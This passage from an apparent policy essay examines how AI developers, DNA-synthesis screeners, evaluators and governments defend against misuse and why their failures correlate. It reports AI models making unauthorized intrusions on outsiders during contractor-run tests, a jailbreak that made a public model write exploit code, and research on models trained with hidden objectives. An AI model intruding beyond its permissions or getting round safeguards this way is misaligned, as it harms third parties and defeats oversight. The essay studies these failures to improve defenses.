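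- President Trump signed another extension on February 3, which Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes as retroactive.
- A further stopgap moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

The House of Representatives has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress in November to keep the extension. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

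Even a permanent renewal of the act would do little about Carr, because it covers technical information about cyber threats, which might include a jailbreak but almost certainly not a conversation about viruses. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and legal protections for sharing information about AI risks.

Clear rules matter because people who are unsure of the law may share less than it allows. In August 2001, an FBI analyst kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Mihdhar because of rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases. The 9/11 Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules.

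### Sharing evidence without sharing mistakes

Companies could share their evidence but not their verdicts. In the cascade example, a company that saw the findings of all five checks would count three signs of danger and two of honesty, and refuse Carr. American banks already do something similar. The Patriot Act lets them exchange information about suspected money laundering, but a bank generally may not reveal whether it has filed a suspicious activity report.

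Raw evidence contains more personal information than a verdict, so this design works best for technical clues or for the few customers who already look suspicious. The design also can't protect anyone from false evidence. If Carr forges a letter from a university and the first company passes it on, every recipient may believe it. Companies should record where each item came from so that recipients don't mistake copies of the same letter for independent confirmation.

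Each institution could also record its own judgment before it sees anyone else's. Three evaluators could test a model separately, submit their conclusions on the same day and then compare them. If two find it safe and one does not, they know to examine where their findings differ. The credit-rating agencies did roughly the opposite when they adjusted their ratings toward a competitor's more lenient assumptions.

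OpenAI and Anthropic tried part of this in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with tasks such as planning terrorist attacks. But separate judgments take time, so they are better for deciding whether to release a model than for stopping an attack in progress. If Carr's order is about to ship, the DNA company needs the developer's warning immediately.

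How much institutions should share also depends on whether they run the same layer of defense or different ones. Rival developers should share repairs and attack methods freely, as the makers of DNA screening tools did when they fixed a common weakness. A developer and a DNA company should exchange evidence about serious suspects, but each should judge for itself who is trustworthy so that they don't end up with the same blind spots.

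A government could also keep one checker unconnected to the rest. Suppose the other defenders rely on a shared database that misses 5% of dangerous customers, and the isolated checker misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous customers get past both. Connecting the checker to the database might cut its miss rate to 5%, but if it then missed the same customers as everyone else, 5% would get through.

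The isolated checker would need authority as well as separate information. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with other agencies that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, though it had seen much of the same evidence. The joint estimate included the bureau's dissent but kept the majority's conclusion.

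## What makes nominally independent institutions fail together?

Even a checker that uses no shared database may have the same funder, contractor or AI model as the institutions around it. These links rarely appear on an organization chart. They are most harmful when they connect different layers of defense.

### Money

Credit-rating agencies and Gujarat's pollution auditors took fees from the firms they judged. Some AI evaluators refuse such fees. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, accepts no compensation for this work, according to its *Featured Research*. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units by which developers charge for model use. Free access is a weaker tie than a fee, but an evaluator can't work without it, and the developer can decline to renew it.

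A shared donor can link institutions that never deal with each other. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, supported both the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. When the exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants. Both organizations survived because they had other donors. If both had relied mainly on the fund, they might have closed, and one bankruptcy could have weakened oversight of both AI and biology.

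### Staff and professional circles

Few people know how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, so the same people work for developers, evaluators and governments at different times. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He was also a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, before he became head of AI safety in 2024 at the US government institute now called CAISI. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR.

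A checker who hopes to work for a firm may go easy on it. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the American securities regulator who later moved to private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because a strong record attracted employers. The effect seems to depend on whether the next employer values leniency or skill.

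OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes it harder to trade a favorable finding for a job, but it doesn't change what people have learned to look for.

The wider professional circle is small as well. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), including people from METR, Transluce, SecureBio, FAR.AI and Fathom, all of which test AI systems or campaign for outside checks on them. These signatories could easily share a mistaken view of which dangers matter most. But others come from different traditions, such as Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in facial recognition, and they may notice what the specialists overlook.

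### Suppliers

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks that had little else in common had to stop work on the same day.

AI developers also share suppliers, including the contractors who test their models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. Pattern Labs, renamed Irregular later that year, had worked on computer-security tests for Anthropic too.

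Disclosures in 2026 linked tests run with the contractor Irregular to unauthorized intrusions by models from more than one company. The incidents are a warning about shared contractors, because developers with different owners, executives and models had the same kind of accident while using the same one. They weren't misuse, since nobody had told the models to attack outsiders.

The link covers only the tests Irregular helped run, and there are other explanations for the year's incidents. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, blames the company's own culture. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

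A shared contractor that discovers a mistake at one company can also warn its other clients the same day, if its contracts allow that. For misuse, the greater danger is a mistake that nobody discovers. If the contractor's tests overlook one way of getting a model to help a hacker, every client may receive a reassuring report and release a model with that weakness.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

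Developers, DNA companies and regulators can all use AI models to review suspicious cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied how often such models make the same mistakes. It used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, as well as 20 models' judgments of résumés. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

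On one of the leaderboards, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models that shared characteristics, such as a developer, agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Institutions that buy models from different companies may therefore still get the same mistakes.

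Bradley (2024) found in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* that models' wrong answers were systematically correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the problem has persisted. In its test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Including weaker models put the vote at a slight disadvantage, but a vote among that many models with independent mistakes should have done much better.

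On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Shared mistakes may therefore do less harm when one refusal is enough to stop an attempt than when the decision is made by vote.

Agreement on a wrong answer still isn't quite what a defender needs to know. A gatekeeper usually makes a yes-or-no decision, and two gatekeepers who are both wrong about Carr have necessarily made the same mistake. The important question is how often both are wrong. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that comes closer to answering it. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

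similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a developer's model and a DNA company's model each classify 90% of harmful attempts correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of attempts (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 95%, their similarity is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. They disagree on the other 5%, so each is wrong alone on 2.5% of attempts. Both are wrong on 7.5%, which means the second model catches only a quarter of the attempts the first one misses.

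Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, even after controlling for their accuracy. A regulator that used an AI model to grade developers' safeguards might therefore be too lenient toward a developer whose model resembled its own.

Now suppose Carr writes a convincing story about a vaccine project. The developer's classifier accepts it, and so does the AI assistant that helps the DNA company review customers' explanations. A regulator later checks a sample of cases with a third model, which also accepts the story, so nobody learns that the first two were wrong. Each institution had a good reason to choose the most accurate model it could buy, but if the most accurate models are also the most alike, these choices make joint failure more likely.

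Evaluators have already begun to depend on AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack with only six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they admitted that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

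These studies used exam questions and résumés, so nobody yet knows how similar the models' mistakes are on real attempts at misuse. The software that compares DNA orders with known pathogens also works very differently from a language model. A DNA company keeps more of its independence if it uses that software, rather than a chatbot's assessment of the customer, to choose which orders a person examines.

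### Tests

Separate evaluators may also rely on the same test. SecureBio, which reviews part of Anthropic's risk reports, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Anthropic and xAI both published their models' results on it in 2025. If the test left out a skill that Carr needs, both developers might underestimate the danger, and SecureBio would have difficulty noticing the gap because it helped write the test.

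A common test lets outsiders compare developers and makes it harder for a company to choose an easy test. It is a bad idea only when it is the sole test. Anthropic made a similar point after it and OpenAI tested each other's models, writing that no research team can explore every useful idea for a test alone, according to VentureBeat. Evaluators could all run one public test for comparison, then each design a second test without consulting the others.

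### What embedded evaluators agreed to

Outside evaluators usually have to depend on a company for information about it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to reduce this dependence by letting outsiders work inside their companies. The companies have since signed very different agreements.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. Three of the five arrangements compare as follows:

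| Evaluator | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, data and questions, and employees selected by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
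| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with staff OpenAI has approved | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of earlier runs | Its own report, with redactions and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, Mother Jones reported. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

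The assessors' pay also differs. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Goodfire's position is less clear, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought its work looked much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but it is still awkward for an independent assessor to evaluate a company that might buy it.

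The open letter gives a standard for judging these agreements. Its five minimum conditions are:

- evaluators whom AI companies don't own or govern, who do no other significant business with them and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings;
- several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree;
- openness about methods, findings and terms, with redactions that are limited in time and purpose;
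- protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report;
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close on access and publication. Transluce's terms at OpenAI fall short on access, and Transluce admits that they are not comparable to "employee-like" access. Its chief executive had signed the letter two months earlier, in a personal capacity. He may have reasoned that limited access was better than none. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Even so, evaluators who want access to a company have little power to insist on conditions.

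In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and said that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

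Employees may have their own reasons for saying little to an assessor. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a document of safety ideas with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Whoever was right, the dispute may make other employees less frank. Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

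The assessments at OpenAI therefore depend heavily on what OpenAI chooses to provide. The four evaluators could examine that material honestly and still repeat the same omission. All four are also studying whether models behave as their developers intend, and none is assigned to find out whether a person like Carr could get help with a weapon. OpenAI has used outside testers for such questions before, including whether GPT-5 could help plan laboratory work, but those testers didn't work inside the company.

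Anthropic has a similar gap. SecureBio is the Anthropic evaluator most relevant to Carr, but it is in the lowest of the company's three access tiers, so it carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights later.

### Is METR independent?

METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them and ask one for terms that the other has already granted. But a mistake in METR's methods or the loss of a donor could affect both assessments. METR also has few staff for the job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because large banks, to which Anthropic had compared itself, have whole teams of resident examiners.

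Critics such as the writer SE Gyges doubt that METR is independent at all, and its personal ties give some reason for doubt. Its founder used to work at OpenAI. Its former parent organization received grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy while Holden Karnofsky was the foundation's co-chief executive. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined Anthropic himself. These ties don't prove that anyone influenced a finding, but a bank regulator with similar ties to a bank would probably have to let someone else examine it.

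METR's work is better evidence of its independence than its connections are, and some of that work criticizes companies it evaluates. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that automate research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the report used a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator five months later, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But we can't tell from one case what would happen if METR found something that threatened a profitable release.

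METR also discloses its reliance on companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their internal models and non-public information, then approved which of that information METR could disclose. METR says the companies had no editorial control, but their power over disclosure meant they could still limit how much of the evidence readers saw.

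METR therefore seems to decide its own conclusions and to be largely independent in funding, but less independent in its staff and information. A government wanting a second opinion on METR's findings would do better to choose a team with different training and its own power to demand documents than another nonprofit from the same circle.

### Measuring dependence

The most direct way to test whether two institutions fail together is to send both the same disguised cases. A tester could invent 1,000 customers who each ask a chatbot for help and then order matching DNA. Senior managers would have to agree in advance, but the staff who review the cases shouldn't know which ones are tests. If a test order passed screening, the supplier would have to cancel it before making the DNA.

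Suppose the chatbot helps 100 of these customers. The tester sends their orders to the DNA company, along with 100 orders chosen at random from all 1,000. If the company misses 10 orders in each group, its mistakes seem unrelated to the chatbot's. If it misses 10 of the random orders but 45 of those from customers the chatbot helped, the two layers share a weakness, and 4.5% of attempts get past both instead of the expected 1%. This method is cheap because most of the testing is done on the chatbot, where another attempt costs almost nothing.

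A short test with no joint misses is only weak evidence that joint misses are rare. Testers need about 300 random cases without a joint miss to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and even 1% may be too high when a miss could lead to a pandemic. They should also examine each joint miss, since knowing why both layers failed may help them find a fix.

Governments could test evaluators in a similar way by giving several of them a model with a planted flaw. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such an exercise at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data. A larger exercise could measure how often METR, Apollo and government testers miss the same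 flaw, and how much of the difference in their results comes from access rather than skill.

Tests are expensive, so defenders also need a way to decide what to test. A public register could list each institution's main funders, testing contractors, AI models and recent staff moves. The European Union already does something similar in finance. Banks and insurers there have had to report their contracts with technology suppliers since 2025, and in November 2025 supervisors used the reports to identify 19 suppliers critical to the whole sector. A register for misuse defenses might show, for example, that a developer's evaluator and a DNA company's adviser both depend on one foundation. Part of it might have to stay confidential, because an attacker could use it to find the supplier whose failure would weaken the most layers of defense.

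A register would miss some dependence, though. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without sharing a funder or contractor, so testers should also test some pairs of institutions with no known connection.

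## What does division cost in delay, gaps and accountability?

Two firms have to agree on secrecy, timing and who cancels the orders before a test can send 1,000 invented customers through a chatbot and then a DNA company. A single firm that ran both layers could tell its staff to do it. Divided defenders have to coordinate like this even if nothing ever goes wrong. Division can also leave a danger outside every institution's remit, so that nobody acts on it, and make it hard to hold anyone responsible when something does go wrong.

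The work of coordinating institutions grows faster than their number. Four institutions that all deal directly with each other have six relationships to maintain, while eight have 28. When several bodies must approve something, everyone waits for the slowest. If each of five agencies has an independent 10% chance of taking more than a month, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

### Two models that the US government held back

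In June 2026 the US government limited access to two new AI models because it feared people would use them for cyberattacks. It had only just begun to write rules for such cases. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated June 2, gave three departments 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

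An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that the shorter period let developers combine government testing with their other preparations without delaying any release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the framework existed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. The public got Fable, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems got Mythos, which had fewer. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

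On June 12 at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The department's legal authority was uncertain. The letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a regulation about exports that might help foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had often sent such private letters to companies that export semiconductor equipment to China, as Just Security points out. But it had advised for years that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with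 employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to. One department took the decisive step alone, even though the president had divided the work on AI testing among many agencies.

Nobody outside the government knew what standard Fable had failed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that recalling models over such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, later reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Kessler answered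 that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Axios reported in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) that OpenAI met little resistance when it updated a cybersecurity model that rivaled Mythos ten days after the order.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next general model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, OpenAI submitted a list of customers and received feedback, but the criteria were unclear.

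| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Form | Binding order | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | Customers the government had approved |
| Published standard | None | None |
| How long the public waited | 19 days, until July 1 | 13 days, until July 9 |

Both delays were shorter than the 30 days in the executive order, so their length alone is a weak objection. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who notes that he is not speaking for OpenAI, makes the stronger objection that even the officials running what he considers a de facto licensing system did not seem to know what a developer must do to get a license. He expected them to keep refusing until they had a standard. Each week of uncertainty is expensive because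 developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. He still considers the government's security concerns serious and legitimate.

Others involved were also divided. OpenAI did not want the process to become the norm, though Altman thought officials were "overall doing a good job in a very difficult situation". Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Kessler doubted that more regulation would produce more security. He also told the committee that companies now knew his agency had tools to use against those that ignored the voluntary route, which suggests that the route may not be fully voluntary.

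The episode is poor evidence that dividing authority slows defenders down. One department blocked Fable within three days of its release, and lifting the block took much longer because nobody had agreed on what would make the model safe enough. Anthropic responded quickly to the government by training a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. TD Bank's regulators had waited a decade for a comparable response from the bank. But if weaker models could do the same things, the new classifier prevented little harm.

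The request to OpenAI may be harder to challenge than the order to Anthropic, because a court can cancel an order, but a company that agrees to a request has technically chosen to wait. The rules remained obscure afterward. The White House finalized its framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

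### Warnings that never reach the next institution

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately flew it into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French accident investigators found that a doctor had diagnosed him with a possible psychosis two weeks earlier and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. None of the doctors treating him told the airline or the aviation authority. Doctors in Germany could be punished for revealing a patient's secrets. The law allowed exceptions for serious danger, but the doctors had no clear guidance on when one applied. The airline relied on pilots to report their own illnesses, and he had reason to hide his.

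OpenAI had to make a similar decision in June 2025, when it banned a Canadian user whose conversations had raised concerns about violence. It considered telling the police but concluded that the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Nobody can know whether an earlier warning would have prevented the killings.

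If the developer bans Carr and tells nobody, Carr can still order DNA. A firm that ran both layers would not need a threshold for warning another institution, although the FBI's handling of the Phoenix memo suggests that warnings also get lost inside organizations.

### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the results.

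When many officials contribute to a harm, Thompson preferred to judge each one's own conduct. An official is responsible if what he did or failed to do contributed to the harm, unless he was excusably ignorant or had no real choice. His share doesn't shrink because others contributed too, and he can't excuse himself by arguing that someone else would have done the same. Thompson rejected the common approach of blaming whoever is in charge, because that person may not have known about the decision or been able to change it. He also rejected the common approach of blaming the whole group, because it treats the official who objected the same as the one who pushed the plan through.

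Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared four answers in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). Outsiders can hold the organization responsible, or its leaders, or all its members equally, or each member for his own part. Punishing the organization is simple, but shareholders or taxpayers who had no part in the decision may bear the cost. Bovens thought the last answer most promising, provided that individuals have a real chance to object. An engineer who would lose his job for speaking up has less of a choice than Thompson's test requires.

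Both men were mainly concerned with what happens inside organizations. The problem is in one respect worse between separate institutions, because an AI developer and a DNA company have no common boss to blame.

### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, burned on June 14, 2017, and 72 people died. Contractors had recently covered it with panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, attributed the disaster to failures by many institutions.

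Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed how dangerous they were when folded into the box-like shape used on the tower. The British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, relied on information from Arconic and issued a misleading certificate. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had passed a fire test by adding fire-resistant boards that it left out of its marketing.

The companies renovating the tower relied on each other. Harley, which installed the cladding, paid too little attention to fire safety because it thought others on the project, and ultimately the council's building inspectors, would make sure the design was safe. Exova, the fire consultant, promised that a later version of its report would confirm that the work would not help a fire spread up the outside, but it never produced that version. The inspectors then approved the work without examining it properly. The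 government had known since a test in 2001 that panels of this type could burn violently, but it did not publish the result or tighten its guidance.

Grenfell resembles AI misuse more closely than the mortgage crisis does, because the inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers. The manufacturers got past a certifier, several contractors and a public inspector, who each expected someone else to have checked. These organizations were separate, but most of them used the same information from the manufacturers.

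Hardly anyone accepted blame. Richard Millett, the inquiry's lead lawyer, said that anyone who believed all the companies' opening statements would conclude that everybody had done what they were supposed to do. In 2024 the police said prosecutors would probably not decide on criminal charges until the end of 2026, more than nine years after the fire.

### Who would answer for Carr?

The companies at Grenfell broke rules or neglected their jobs. Suppose instead that Carr releases a pathogen after every institution has followed its own rules. The developer's safeguards met its published framework, but Carr wrote like a student and the classifier didn't block him. The DNA company used a screener that NIST had verified, and NIST had updated the official list on schedule. Carr's sequence matched nothing on that list, so nobody asked what it was for. A forum had closed his account, but for an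 unrelated violation.

Carr is guilty, and a court can send him to prison. It is harder to say who else should answer for the deaths. By Thompson's test, the developer and the DNA company both contributed to them, because either could have stopped him. Their best excuse is ignorance, but it is only partly convincing. Each knew that its own layer missed some attempts and assumed that the other layers would catch enough of them, which was a guess if nobody had ever tested the layers together.

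The officials who wrote a rule for each layer but none for how the layers work together would have the most to explain, especially if someone had warned them. They would also be among the hardest people to sue, because American law generally protects the federal government from lawsuits over policy choices.

Following the rules would not guarantee the companies protection from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs at the time did not carry reliable radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A developer could similarly be negligent even if its safeguards were as good as its rivals'.

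Victims would still have to prove that a company's carelessness caused their harm. Carr's crime might break the legal link between the two, unless the company should have foreseen it. If Carr had to get past both layers, the attack required both companies to fail, so neither can argue that its own failure made no difference. A company can argue this if its competitors would also have served him. The argument may be useful in court, though Thompson thought it a poor moral excuse.

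### Five remedies

A government could name one body to lead the whole defense. The Grenfell inquiry recommended a single construction regulator answering to a single minister, because responsibility had been scattered across government. It also recommended that the regulator test and certify products. In 2025 the British government agreed to create the regulator but declined to give it that role, because a regulator that judged its own certificates would have a conflict of interest. A similar limit seems right for a body that leads on AI misuse. It could record who covers each danger, run joint tests and tell Congress about gaps that nobody has filled. But if it could also order a gatekeeper to approve something the gatekeeper wanted to refuse, it would become a single point of failure.

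A duty to notify would address cases like Germanwings if it included a clear threshold. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and proposed a common scale for their severity, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A company could use such a scale to decide what to report without guessing what officials want. But if the scale underrated some kind of jailbreak, every company using it would ignore that kind. Punishing every missed report could also lead companies to over-report, as banks do. If all reports went to one overworked office, that office would be a single point of failure, so sending urgent reports to two agencies would be safer.

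In a joint investigation, the institutions involved in a failure examine it together and compare their records, such as Carr's chat log and his DNA order. But companies that may be sued have an interest in agreeing on an explanation that blames none of them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, lets manufacturers and airlines help collect the facts but excludes their lawyers and does the analysis itself. Joint investigators don't run any of the defenses, so they don't create a single point of failure, but a mistaken explanation could lead every institution to make the same useless repair.

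Shared liability gives each company a reason to care whether the others are careful, but the way they split it affects whether each company pays for its own precautions. Suppose an extra check costs a company $5 million a year and eliminates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would do $10 billion in damage. The check is worth $10 million a year to society. If three companies split the damages equally, the check saves this company only about $3.3 million a year, so the company won't pay for it. Making the company liable for the full amount would solve that problem only if it could pay. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the check is worth only $1 million a year to it.

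American nuclear operators use a larger pool. After a serious accident at one plant, the owners of all the other plants may have to help pay compensation, which gives them a strong reason to watch each other. The same arrangement among AI developers and DNA companies would create a new common cause of failure, because one disaster could drain every firm's safety budget at once. A government fund or outside insurers could cover part of the cost.

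An independent accident investigator has the fewest drawbacks of the five. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that the agency could criticize the department's work. It can recommend changes but not impose them, so a mistaken report doesn't automatically disable anything. Courts may not use its conclusions about a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This keeps its work separate from disputes over who pays, but it also means someone else has to establish blame.

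Such a body needs legal protection. The United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board by executive action in 2022, and the board sharply criticized Microsoft in its report on a Chinese intrusion into the company's email service. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone networks. An investigator for AI misuse also could not just wait for disasters, since the first one might be a pandemic. It could start with near misses, such as the weakness Amazon found in Fable or a test order that got past both a chatbot and a DNA company.

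## Which defenses work better under one organization?

If dividing defenses causes delay, gaps and disputes over blame, the obvious alternative is to put them under one organization. Suppose one company ran both the chatbot and the DNA service that Carr uses. It could connect his questions with his order and stop him within minutes. If it failed, it could not blame another gatekeeper.

A single owner could also spend money where it does the most good. Suppose the chatbot's safeguards and the DNA check each miss 10% of attempts, and their misses are independent. Each extra $1 million spent on the chatbot's safeguards halves their misses, while the same amount spent on the DNA check cuts its misses by only a tenth. Two separate organizations that each spend $1 million on their own layer would reduce the share of attempts that get past both from 1% to 0.45%. A single owner would spend the whole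 $2 million on the chatbot's safeguards and reduce that share to 0.25%.

### What firms do better than contracts

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using a market is costly. Buyers have to find a supplier, negotiate terms and make a contract, while an employer can tell an employee what to do. But managers make more mistakes as a firm grows, so Coase expected a firm to expand only until organizing one more transaction inside it cost as much as buying the same thing outside.

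The economist Oliver Williamson explained which transactions belong inside a firm. Contracts work well when both parties can foresee their needs and easily find another partner. But if the future is uncertain and one party has invested in something useful only to the other, either side can exploit the other's dependence when they renegotiate. Inside a firm, a manager can settle such a dispute with an order.

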